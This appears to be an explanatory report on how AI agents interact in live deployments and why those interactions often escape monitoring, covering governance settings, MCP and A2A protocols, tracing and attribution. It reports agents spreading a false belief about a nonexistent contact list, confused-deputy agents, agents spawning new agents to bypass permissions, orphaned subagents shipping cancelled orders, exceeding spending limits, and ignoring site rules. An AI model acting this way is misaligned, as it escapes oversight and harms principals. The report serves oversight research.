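# Unmonitored interactions between AI agents in live deployments

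## What counts as an unmonitored interaction between agents

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. Companies and individuals now run these agents, which increasingly interact with one another by exchanging messages, editing the same files, handing off work and trading. An interaction is unmonitored when nobody who could correct it learns what happened in time to do so.

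In a hypothetical case, a customer tells her personal agent to return a pair of boots for a refund. The agent opens the shop's support chat, where the shop's agent answers. The shop's agent looks up the order, finds that the return window closed two days ago and offers store credit. The customer's agent accepts. The exchange takes forty seconds, and the customer receives a one-line message that the return is arranged.

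No person read the exchange. The customer saw only the one line. The shop has a transcript under her name, but nothing in it shows that software typed her half. The company that runs her agent may have a record of how the agent settled on store credit, but the shop cannot access it. If she complains a month later, the shop's record will show that a customer agreed to credit.

Consumers' agents are starting to appear as users of companies' customer-facing services, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government.

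### Agents, principals and the links between them

Under Reid and colleagues' definition, a system is an agent if it runs in a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out that step through a tool, and the result returns to the model as input for the next plan. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. Contact between agents matters because each plan depends on what the agent last observed. If that was another agent's output, the other agent helps determine what it does next.

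An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The counterparty is the agent, person or organisation on the other side of the interaction. Subagents are further agents that an agent starts to do parts of its task. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that every subagent is one more thing that can malfunction, and that stopping an agent may mean stopping its subagents too, which is hard for anyone who cannot tell that they exist. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents because each works from its own context.

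An interaction occurs whenever one agent's output changes what another agent does or knows. It can be direct, through a message, or indirect, through a shared medium such as a file store, a codebase or a market.

A well-documented indirect case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the number 93 in its name. Reid and colleagues report that every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real, and that four agents spent four days searching. After o3's first request, the false belief could spread through the file without further messages, so someone reading only the agents' messages would have missed why it persisted.

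### What monitoring consists of, and four ways it fails

Monitoring has three parts: recording what agents do, reviewing the record, and being able to act on it in time. The basic record is the trace, an ordered list of one task's messages, model calls and tool calls. Recording and reviewing are not much use without the ability to act in time. In the AI Village, agents searched for a list that did not exist. People saw the error and repeatedly told the agents there was no list, but this had no effect, and each agent lost more than eight hours before a person ended the search.

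According to *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, a defence can assess only the interactions it can observe and act only on the parts of the system it controls. A defence meant for prevention must also act before the harm becomes irreversible.

Monitoring requires a record of the interaction, but that record can be brief. Chan and colleagues distinguish real-time monitoring from activity logs, and compare real-time monitoring to a messaging app filter that deletes a harmful text without storing the conversation. Some cloud providers were already offering business customers language models on no-logging terms, with real-time checks for abuse. Such checks catch only what they can recognise at the time, and they leave little evidence for anyone who later investigates what went wrong.

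With those three parts in view, monitoring can fail in four ways:

1. Nobody recorded the exchange.
2. Several parties recorded pieces of it, and nobody can join the pieces.
3. A usable record exists, and nobody reviewed it.
4. Somebody reviewed it, but too late to prevent or undo the harm.

These are separate categories because they need different remedies. Better logging fixes the first but doesn't help with the third. The second usually needs an agreement between organisations, and the fourth needs either faster review or slower agents. One exchange can also fail in several ways at once. The boots transcript is a fragment that nobody read, so joining it to the other half would have completed the record but still left it unread.

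An exchange that a company logs in full but nobody opens is unmonitored, even though anyone could look, because the log had no influence on events while they were happening. It belongs under the third failure. This is milder than having no record, because somebody can still establish which agents caused the outcome and which principals answer for them, a process usually called attribution. That is possible only until the log is deleted. Chan and colleagues mention a Google provision under which logs lasted 72 hours, so an investigator who arrived on the fourth day would find no record, which is the first failure.

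A reviewer who approves everything is a difficult case. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until approving becomes a reflex, so that actions are nominally reviewed but nobody actually evaluates them. This is hard to tell apart from real review from the outside, so they suggest adding known bad outputs to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. A program that reads traces also counts as a reviewer, provided that somebody able to act is told what it flags.

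Pricing agents that never exchange a message are harder to classify. For example, two shops might sell the same kettle on one marketplace, with each shop's agent adjusting its price in response to the other's public price. After some weeks, both prices could be higher than they would be under competition. The agents are interacting, because each one's output changes what the other does, and the result may amount to price collusion without any agreement. But the prices were public, and each shop may have kept complete logs of its own agent.

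For either shop, this is the second failure, because each holds half of the pattern and cannot see the reasoning behind the other half. For the marketplace, which holds both series of prices, it is the third or the fourth, depending on whether and when anyone there looked for matching movements. The type of failure therefore depends on the observer, so calling an exchange "unmonitored" requires saying by whom. If the marketplace looked for matching movements, it would be doing population-level monitoring, which means watching for patterns across many agents and owners that no single agent's trace shows. Chan and colleagues anticipated this need, noting that one agent moving money quickly may be harmless, while vast numbers of agents doing the same could overload a system or crash a stock.

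This broad definition includes many harmless exchanges, and some will be left unmonitored on purpose because monitoring all of them would be too intrusive. If agents handle people's errands, correspondence and purchases, a record of what the agents do is nearly a record of what those people do. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason to collect data in proportion to an activity's risk.

### What one organisation can see

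How much of an exchange any one party can observe depends mostly on who controls the agents at each end. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent in the system. Examples include a company's coding agents on a private codebase and an internal IT help desk. The organisation can switch off any agent and can, in principle, inspect everything, including the agents' permissions and shared files. In practice, the reasoning behind a decision may be spread across several agents' contexts, so no single log holds all of it, and the agents may act faster than people can read.

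Under federated governance, several organisations run agents under agreed common rules, as sellers do on a marketplace. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which crosses between two national regulators and is routine because both work within one international framework. Each organisation sees its own agents in full but cannot inspect how a counterparty has designed or configured its agent. The two sides' logs stay separate unless the participants build a way to link them. If the rules require participants to share data, whoever operates the framework may see more than any participant.

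In an open environment, agents interact without a common authority or agreed rules. An organisation sees only its own agent and whatever the counterparty chooses to send. It may not know who the other principal is, what that principal wants, or even whether the counterparty is an AI agent. Keeping a list of bad actors helps little, since an agent that has behaved badly can return under a different identity.

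The shop in the boots example probably believes it is in the first setting, with its own agent, chat window and logs. Reid and colleagues warn against this mistake, because once a customer connects her own agent, the system contains an agent that the shop does not govern. If she is a known customer who has accepted terms of use and can be relied on to keep them, the setting is federated. Otherwise, it is open. This conflicts somewhat with their claim that an organisation enters a wider setting by choosing where to deploy. Here the customer widened the setting without any change by the shop, which may never find out.

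### Why safe agents can make an unsafe system

Interactions between agents matter because testing each agent beforehand is not enough, even within a single company. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) imagine a human resources agent that processes new hires and must coordinate with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up pay. They argue that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together, even when they have one owner and aligned objectives.

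Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a proof of one version of the claim. It needs only three items. Let u₁ be the ability to read payroll records, u₂ the ability to send mail outside the company, and f the forbidden result that payroll records leave the company (the labels are an illustration; the structure is Spera's). There is one rule: whoever has u₁ and u₂ together can reach f. Write cl(A) for everything reachable from a set of abilities A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Then:

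- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

An agent with only one of the two abilities passes any test for f. But if one agent has the first ability and another has the second, they can reach the forbidden result by combining them, even though neither agent has changed. The argument depends on the rule requiring both abilities together. If every rule required just one ability, one of the agents could already reach anything the pair could, and testing each agent separately would be enough.

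Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. He reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 multi-tool task sequences from two public benchmarks contained this kind of joint dependency. That figure shows how common the structure is in ordinary work, but it doesn't measure how often the structure leads to harm. Spera works at a company, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent on the checking method, so there is reason to be cautious about the method's usefulness, though the proof doesn't depend on it.

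The obvious remedy is to test the agents' combined abilities. A company can do this for its own agents, but when its agent interacts with someone else's, nobody has a list of both agents' abilities.

Besides pooling their abilities, agents can cause trouble by following rules that are each sound but conflict with one another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of pulling left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for the untrained models. The models are now old and the experimenters created the conflict deliberately, so the result shows that such failures are possible but not how often they occur. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication between agents to reduce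 these failures when everyone wants the same outcome. They are less hopeful when principals want different things. Aligning each agent with its principal's wishes does not prevent conflict between the principals, and may carry that conflict into the agents' interactions.

A failure caused by a single agent can easily be mistaken for one caused by interaction. To distinguish them, Yang and colleagues propose removing the link between the agents and running the task again. If the failure persists unchanged, it came from the agent. If it shrinks, interaction had amplified it, and if it disappears, the combination of agents produced it. This test doesn't work for failures such as collusion, which are defined by a relationship between agents. Yang and colleagues also say that interaction does not always make a system less secure, and that the same design may raise or lower risk depending on the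 models and their roles.

### Where the concern came from

People worried about groups of machines before language models existed. Hammond and colleagues cite Mogul's 2006 work on failures that emerge only among several systems, and Manheim's 2019 study of multi-agent failures. The example nearly everyone in the field uses is the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in US share prices.

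In January 2024, when agents still struggled with simple tasks, Chan and colleagues defined visibility as knowing who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. They assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to achieve it. They also explained that the company running an agent can generally see all its inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to keep them, while a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its tool.

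In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues catalogued multi-agent risks under three headings: miscoordination between agents that share a goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion between agents that should compete. They criticized developers for building and testing systems in isolation when those systems would soon interact. Later that year, an essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that no institutional framework then required or enabled AI laboratories to test their agents against each other's.

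The Gradient Institute's 2025 study examined agents interacting within a single organisation, and its 2026 follow-up examined agents interacting across organisations. In its summary of the 2026 study, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) acknowledges that none of the failures is entirely new, but says that agents make them faster and larger and leave people fewer chances to catch them. The industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 still rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, but their agents could already interact by accident through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

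## How agents in production come into contact

Agents come into contact either because somebody connected them or because their work overlapped without anyone planning it. A company that builds a connection at least knows there are interactions to monitor, but when two agents meet through a shared calendar or a support chat, there may be nobody who knows they are interacting.

### Orchestrators and their subagents

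The best-established form of planned contact is between an agent and its subagents. When a programmer asks a coding agent such as Claude Code to find a bug, that agent, called the orchestrator, can start several subagents to search different parts of the code in parallel. Each subagent receives written instructions and returns a written result. The vendor built this mechanism into the agent, so the programmer may set off several interactions by typing one sentence.

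If the instructions are ordinary prose, the receiving agent has to guess whatever they leave out. Reid and colleagues give an invented example in which a contractor asks an office chatbot for flights to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without naming the departure city. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the request had been a form with a required box for the departure airport, the booking agent would have seen the empty box and asked.

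Some customer-service systems use a more restricted arrangement, in which a router agent reads the customer's question and hands it to a specialist agent. The specialist receives the whole original conversation, and often only one agent is active at a time, which makes misunderstandings unlikely.

Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups in mid-2026 to find out how common this was. Most organisations had several agents but were not building systems of connected ones. None had yet deliberately linked agents across several business functions through an explicit protocol. The exceptions to the general pattern were coding agents that start subagents and agents that come into contact through shared files. The sample was small (the acknowledgements thank ten people for advice on industry practice), so it could easily have missed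 companies that were further ahead.

### Protocols for tools and for messages

Two open standards make it easier to connect agents on purpose. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, standardises how agents use tools. A developer writes a program, called an MCP server, that offers an agent one or more tools for tasks such as searching a database or sending an email. The agent sends a request and the server returns a result.

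MCP use has grown quickly. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 tools from public MCP servers. For the servers with download records, monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Over a slightly longer period, the share of downloads that went to tools that can change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27 to 65 per cent. These figures count installations, not how often agents used the tools, and exclude private servers.

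An agent that uses a database through MCP comes into contact with another agent only if a second agent does the work behind the tool or later reads what the first one wrote to the database. MCP download figures don't distinguish these cases from use that involves no other agent.

The other standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), is for contact between agents. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects, two months later. Previously, developers had to write custom code for every pair of agents that they wanted to connect across different companies' software. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, uses the example of a planning agent that asks another company's agent for a driving route. The exchange goes roughly like this:

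1. **Discovery.** The planning agent fetches the other agent's "agent card", a file at a fixed address on the other company's website. It can also get the card from a private registry, or from settings that somebody entered by hand.
2. **Reading the card.** The card lists the agent's skills, the addresses where it accepts requests and the ways a caller can prove its identity. The planning agent picks the first address on the list that it is able to use.
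3. **Request.** The planning agent identifies itself and sends a message, which can hold text, a file or structured data. Here the message asks for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls.
4. **Work.** The other agent may answer a simple request immediately. Otherwise it opens a task with its own identifier and reports the task's state, such as "submitted" or "working". If it needs more information or a credential, the task pauses until the planning agent supplies it.
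5. **Result.** The other agent returns its output, which A2A calls an artifact, and marks the task as completed. A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected.

A2A hides everything else by design. The planning agent cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. It also cannot see where the other agent gets help, so a third company's agent might do half the work while the planning agent sees only that the task is "working". This secrecy appeals to companies because they can offer an agent to outsiders without revealing how it works. But it also means that a customer cannot recover the other agent's side of the exchange by keeping better logs of its own.

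The agent card also deserves some caution, because the agent's owner writes it. An orchestrator reads the card's list of skills when deciding where to send work, and Ghumare compares the example requests in that list to product copy. The protocol gives the orchestrator no way to test the card's claims.

### How an outside agent joins a company's own system

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (August 2026), the cloud data company Eon gives a detailed account of using A2A in a live deployment. Eon's assistant, Buzz, answers questions about a customer's business by passing them to specialist agents. About twenty specialists run inside the same service as Buzz, so it can reach them with an ordinary function call. Eon moved two others out of that service because they needed their own release schedules, and one of them also held credentials that Buzz did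 not need.

Eon also wanted customers to be able to add their own agents. A customer's administrator pastes in a web address and credentials, Buzz fetches the agent card, and the next question may go to the new agent. Eon doesn't have to release new code and never sees the agent's source code.

Until the administrator does this, the system is under singular governance. Afterwards it contains an agent that Eon can neither inspect nor change. The system becomes federated if Eon's agreement with the customer includes rules for that agent. If the agent has no such rules, or if it passes questions to unknown agents elsewhere, at least one link in the system is open. Eon kept some control over the contact through a switch that separates agents Buzz may choose by itself from agents it may use only when a person names them.

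Eon knows when this happens because the administrator has to register the agent, but a company whose customers bring their own agents may get no notice.

An insurer might use three agents, one to read claims, one to assess them and one to issue payments. The insurer owns all three and has tested them together. A policyholder then tells her personal agent to claim for a stolen bicycle. Her agent fills in the form, answers the reading agent's questions and rewords its answers when asked for more evidence. As with the boots refund, an outside agent has joined the system without any change to the company's software. The system is now open unless enforceable terms of use cover her agent.

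Her agent's text can pass beyond the reading agent to the assessing agent, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents tend to assume upstream requests are authorised. The insurer may have designed its checks to catch honest mistakes among its own agents, but they now have to handle text from an agent whose task is to get the claim paid.

### Personal agents and AI browsers

The policyholder's agent might be OpenClaw or Hermes, personal agents that pursue open-ended requests with wide freedom. OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can install it. Reid and colleagues point out that a company usually has to get an agent past its risk and compliance staff, while a consumer can approve her own. Consumers may therefore bring agents into contact with companies faster than companies connect agents to one another.

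Meta's personal agent, Muse, became fully available on 22 September 2026. It runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, where it uses a browser. DataDome, which sells bot protection, recorded 29.1 million requests from Muse in the first 12 days (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). In a sample of this traffic, 8.9 per cent of requests went to login, payment, account creation, shopping cart or form pages, and most of these went to forms.

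Some of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted use agents to turn submitted documents into structured records. If a customer's agent completes a form and a company's agent processes it, the form carries a message between the two agents, though neither side set out to connect them. The same can happen with a supplier's invoice or a reply to a support email.

Companies often have no reliable way to tell whether a visitor to their website is an AI agent. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* covers 30 agent products as they stood at the end of 2025, based on public information. Only one of them, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website check where a request came from, though signing may have spread since. Browser agents often ignored robots.txt, the file in which a website sets out its rules for automated visitors. Their developers argued that rules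 for bots shouldn't apply because the agents were acting for a user. Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication, quotes the researchers' finding that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI.

Many websites don't stop automated visitors. DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3 per cent of the sites let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). AI requests to login pages had also risen eightfold in six months. DataDome has a commercial interest in making websites look poorly defended, and a test bot is not necessarily an agent. Still, sites that let all ten bots through probably don't keep a careful count of the agents that visit them.

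### Shared documents, calendars and codebases

Agents can come into contact within a single company. One employee's assistant moves a meeting in a shared calendar, and a colleague's assistant reads the new time and reschedules a delivery to fit. The IT department gave each assistant access to the calendar but no direct connection to the other, so only the changed entry passes between them. The second assistant may read it hours after the first has finished.

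Agents come into contact the same way in codebases, when one programmer's agent edits a file and another programmer's agent later builds on the edit. The false list in the AI Village also persisted through a shared file.

Software suppliers have made contact between agents more likely by adding them to everyday office products used by staff who never asked for an agent. Microsoft's Scout, for example, works in the background with a person's chat, email, calendar and contacts.

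Digital Commerce 360 reports that agents in business software often start automatically when an email arrives or a database changes. An email from one agent could therefore start another, and if that second agent updates a customer record, the change could start a third. Each trigger may be sensible by itself, and a different team may have set up each one.

No one has published an estimate of how often agents meet like this. Counting these meetings would be difficult even within one company, because an assistant that works through an employee's account can leave the same entry in a file's history as the employee would.

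### Marketplaces and payments

Payment companies are preparing for agents that buy things. Mastercard's programme is called Agent Pay. The company wants shopping agents to use tokenised versions of consumers' chosen cards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). A token replaces the card number, so the agent can pay without handling the number. Mastercard has also formed partnerships with OpenAI and the Chinese technology company Tencent, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026). Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production by late October 2026 and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

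In most of the purchases that the card networks describe, an agent pays a merchant, which may have only an ordinary checkout page, so these numbers don't show that agents are trading with each other. Christian Rau, a senior vice president at Mastercard, distinguished payments to merchants from payments between agents in EconoTimes' *Mastercard Executive Outlines Two Payment Flows for Agentic Commerce*, published in late November 2026. He expects purchases from merchants to build on existing online shopping. He said that payments between agents would be frequent and very small, but that the uses for them had not yet emerged.

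When an agent makes a purchase, it interacts with another agent if the merchant uses one to set the price or answer questions. The two agents then exchange an offer, perhaps a counter-offer, and finally a payment. Companies might set up such interactions deliberately, for example in advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, describes how a publisher's selling agent would list its skills, such as answering a deal proposal, on its agent card. An advertiser's buying agent would read several sellers' cards and open a task with the ones it chose.

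Developers are also giving agents direct access to payment services. Stripe and PayPal, which process online payments, publish official MCP servers. Stein found that the number of public servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of the new tools handle cryptocurrency, where there are fewer ways to reverse a payment. But a server's existence doesn't show that anyone has sent money through it, and Stein did not look at who received the payments.

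The advantage of marketplaces and card networks over the other routes is that participants must accept their rules. The payment therefore usually takes place under federated governance, but the conversation that led to it may not. A shopping agent could negotiate with an unknown seller's agent on the open web and then pay through a well-regulated card network, which would see only the payment.

### Registries and sites that agents write for agents

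Agents can also affect one another when one publishes material that another finds later. Most of the MCP servers in Stein's study came from GitHub, the code-sharing site, and others came from Smithery, a public directory of such servers. People or agents who publish a server on these sites normally don't know which agents will use it. The published material consists of code and a description of each tool for agents to read.

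AI agents increasingly help to write that code. Stein searched the public history of each server for signs of AI coding agents, such as a change that named one as co-author or a settings file that such agents use. The share of new servers showing these signs within a month of their creation rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent by February 2026. When an agent uses a tool that another agent helped to write, its behaviour depends partly on the other agent's output, so this counts as an interaction even though the two may have run months apart.

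However, a single settings file was enough to classify a server as AI-assisted, even if a person had checked every line of its code. The count also missed unlabelled AI work. Some of the rise could come from coding agents labelling their work more consistently, since Claude Code alone accounted for 69 per cent of the AI-assisted servers. The study shows that agents now help to build much of what other agents rely on, but not how many of these tools were released without a person reading their code.

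A2A has no equivalent public directory, because its specification does not define a standard interface for registries. Agents also write mainly for other agents on some websites, the best known of which is the message board Moltbook. Any agent that can browse the web may also read text that another agent wrote, on a page that does not identify the author as an AI.

### What the estimates of scale leave out

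The largest figures for automated traffic mostly cover bots other than AI agents. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, put automated systems at 57.5 per cent of requests for web content in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). The figure includes every kind of bot, even programs that only copy pages for search engines.

DataDome's count is narrower but has a similar problem. It recorded nearly 25 billion requests from what it calls AI agents in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Two Meta crawlers, which collect and index web pages, made about half of those requests. Agentic browsers, which are much closer to agents in the sense used here, made 58.2 million requests in September, about 0.7 per cent of the average monthly total for the quarter.

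Traffic from those browsers is growing fast, though. It was nearly five times as high in September as in August, and it more than tripled even without Muse. Pogorelec also reports that traffic from Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, fell by 65 per cent between July and September, so growth is uneven and a single product launch can change the total. These figures all come from one vendor's customers. They count requests, and an agent may make many requests to complete one purchase.

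Figures for A2A are weaker still. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026), the project's own announcement, lists more than 150 organisations that back the standard and reports production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud services. But an organisation can back a standard without using it, and Rijo reports only five users among 22 AI firms. The announcement gives no count of exchanges, which would be hard to produce because no central operator handles A2A messages.

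Reid and colleagues heard from industry that companies rarely connect agents across business functions deliberately. This is compatible with the evidence of growth, because the traffic and download figures mostly show individual agents gaining access to more websites and tools, where they may run into other agents by chance. The consultations also took place before Muse became fully available. If both findings are right, unplanned contact is probably growing faster than planned contact, although nobody has measured either well enough to be sure.

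Nobody has counted the interactions between agents on any of these routes. A website can count its visitors but often can't tell which of them are agents. The company that runs a visiting agent knows what the agent sent, but may not know whether a person, another agent or a simple script replied. Even a rough total would require matching records from both sides.

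## Where the record of an interaction breaks

Matching the two sides' records is difficult even for a single order. Suppose the manager of a dental clinic asks her purchasing agent for 200 boxes of medium nitrile gloves and mentions that one of the dentists is allergic to latex. The agent orders the gloves from a supplier's sales agent on an online marketplace. It says an equivalent product is acceptable but doesn't mention the allergy. The sales agent accepts the order and starts a subagent, which reserves stock in the warehouse and books a courier. Two days later, the clinic receives 200 boxes of latex gloves.

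The manager wants to know whether her agent or the supplier made the mistake. To find out, somebody has to reconstruct a chain of steps across three agents and two companies.

### How a trace is built

Software engineers faced this problem before AI agents existed, because one click on a shopping site can set off work in many separate programs. They solved it by labeling every step. In OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does, the record of one step is a span. Each span has its own identifier, the identifier of the step that triggered it (its parent), and a trace identifier that all the steps of one task share.

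If the labelling worked perfectly, the glove order would leave these spans, all with the same trace identifier:

| Step | Identifier | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's agent receives the manager's request | A1 | none |
| Clinic's agent sends the order | A2 | A1 |
| Supplier's sales agent accepts the order | B1 | A2 |
| Sales agent starts the delivery subagent | B2 | B1 |
| Subagent reserves the gloves | C1 | B2 |
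| Subagent books the courier | C2 | B2 |

An investigator could start at the reservation and follow the parents from C1 to B2, B1, A2 and A1, where the manager made her request. This works only if each program passes the labels along with the work. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* explains that the calling program puts the trace identifier and its own span identifier into the request, and the receiving program reuses the trace identifier and records the caller's span as the parent. On the web, these identifiers normally travel in a "traceparent" header, a line of technical information sent with the request.

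If the order reaches the supplier without those values, the supplier's software generates a new trace identifier and records B1 with no parent. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the first step of any trace has an empty parent field, so B1 looks exactly like the start of a task that began at the supplier. Each company has a trace that looks complete, with no sign that it is half of a longer one.

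Companies also need common names for what they record. OpenTelemetry has been developing these for AI agents, including names for standard operations such as creating an agent, invoking an agent and executing a tool. In June 2026, the project moved this work to a separate repository so that it could progress independently. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 21 August the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release.

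The standard's field names also keep changing. One revision, listed in Greptime (2026), renamed the field for the model's provider from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* tells developers of existing recording software not to switch to newer names by default, since that could disrupt their users. The clinic and the supplier could therefore both follow the standard and still record the same fact under different names.

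A trace that follows the conventions can also leave out a lot. OpenTelemetry recommends recording how much text a model reads and writes, but makes recording the text itself optional, which is reasonable because prompts often contain personal or business information. It requires an agent's identifier only where one applies. With the default settings, the supplier's trace might show when the sales agent invoked the subagent and how long the work took, but not the sales agent's wording about substitutes, which is where the glove order went wrong.

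### What each party can see

The table shows which questions each party could answer from its own records alone. "If kept" means that the party handled the information but may not have stored it.

| Question | Clinic | Supplier | Clinic's model provider | Supplier's model provider | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the manager ask for? | Yes | No | If kept | No | No |
| What was in the order? | Yes | Yes | If kept | If kept | Yes |
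| What did the sales agent tell the subagent? | No | If kept | No | If kept | No |
| Did both agents mean the same thing by "equivalent"? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Would mentioning the allergy have prevented the mistake? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Are other companies' agents making the same mistake? | No | In part | No | In part | In part |

The supplier is in the best position because it controls two of the three agents and the warehouse. It can see that the order was for nitrile and that its subagent chose latex. That may be enough to settle a refund. The clinic can see that its agent left out the allergy, but not whether the supplier's agents would have acted on it.

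The clinic's agent may have used "equivalent" to mean another brand of nitrile glove, while the supplier's agents may have taken it to mean any medium examination glove. This difference is hard to detect because none of the agents would report an error, so someone has to compare how each agent used the word. Reid and colleagues point out that a shared form does not remove this problem, since a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to the two companies that fill it in.

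Model providers would have trouble piecing the exchange together, although the text of each agent's work passes through their systems. If the clinic's agent and the supplier's agents run on the same company's model, that company may have both halves of the exchange for a while. But it would receive them as requests from two unrelated customers, with nothing to mark them as one order, and its contracts may forbid it to combine them.

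### Handoffs that nobody logs

The sales agent passes the delivery job to its subagent in a few lines of text. The warehouse system logs the reservation and the courier's system logs the booking, but the instruction may exist only in the subagent's working context, which disappears when the subagent finishes.

Shapira (2026), in *AI Agents Are Talking, Are You Listening?*, argues that most organisations have this problem with their office software. When a company connects two ordinary applications, somebody approves a list of what one may access in the other, and the security team can later inspect and revoke that approval. When one agent calls another, the connection lasts only as long as the task. Individual requests may appear in the logs of Slack, Salesforce or Google Drive, but those logs are separate, and none captures everything the agents shared.

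Shapira co-founded a security company, Reco, and gives no measurements, so his view of how common this is deserves some caution. It is possible to record the handoff, and OpenTelemetry's conventions include an operation for it, but the supplier would have had to set up the recording before the order went wrong.

Some companies send the traffic between their agents and the models through a gateway that records it. Wang, writing for a company that sells such a gateway, acknowledges that a gateway alone doesn't produce a complete record of what an agent does. Planning, document searches and tool use that happen inside the agent's own software have to be recorded separately.

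Even a full copy of a message can leave out how the recipient understood it. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies log both the message and what each agent inferred from it. Otherwise, the supplier's log might contain the words "equivalent accepted" without showing that the subagent took them to cover latex.

### Shared credentials and the confused deputy

The warehouse log might show that an account named "logistics" reserved the gloves. If the delivery subagent, a returns agent and a nightly stock program all use that account, the entry is accurate but doesn't identify which of them acted. Giving each type of agent its own account helps only partly, because the supplier may have dozens of identical delivery subagents running at once.

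Reid and colleagues describe two other ways to lose the connection between an agent and its principal. One agent may serve several people without recording whose task it was doing, or a company may give an agent an identifier that isn't linked to anyone responsible. They think mature technology can fix all of this within one company.

On the open web, nobody has the authority to issue identities to every agent. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has no incentive to identify anyone else's, and no comparable body issues identities to agents that people run independently. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, the message board for agents, in which security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million registered agents. That is nearly 90 agents per person, so even a reliable count of accounts would have been a poor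 measure of how many people were involved.

Even when each agent has its own credentials, the log can mislead readers about who made a decision. Suppose the delivery subagent lacks permission to substitute products, but the supplier's stock agent has it. The subagent asks the stock agent to release latex gloves for the order, and the stock agent complies because it treats a request from a colleague's agent as legitimate. Security engineers call the stock agent a confused deputy, because it used its own permissions on behalf of an agent that lacked them. The log shows the stock agent making a change it had permission to make. Unless the log also records who asked for the change and on what authority, a reader can't tell that the decision was unauthorised.

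The confused deputy problem also occurs outside AI, but Reid and colleagues think language models are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. In some systems, an agent that lacks a permission can also get around the restriction by starting a new agent that has it.

An agent's authority can also change during a task. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers a purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, then closes a deal above the new limit. An investigator would find a genuine authorisation in the log, and would have to check when the limit changed to see that the authorisation no longer applied when the deal closed.

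### Subagents that outlive their parent

Suppose instead that the clinic notices the problem an hour after ordering and cancels. The supplier stops the sales agent, but the delivery subagent keeps running and ships the gloves anyway. Such a subagent is called orphaned because the agent that started it has stopped and nobody is supervising it.

A complete trace would still link the subagent's later steps to the agent that started it, but perhaps nobody will look for them. An employee who checks the order sees that the clinic cancelled and the sales agent stopped, and has no obvious reason to search for work that continued afterwards. If the subagent also uses the shared "logistics" account, its actions look like ordinary warehouse activity.

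Reid and colleagues attribute orphaned subagents to gaps in how companies track agents from creation to shutdown. They explain the mechanism but give no case from a live system, so it is unclear how often this happens.

### Identifiers dropped at a company's boundary

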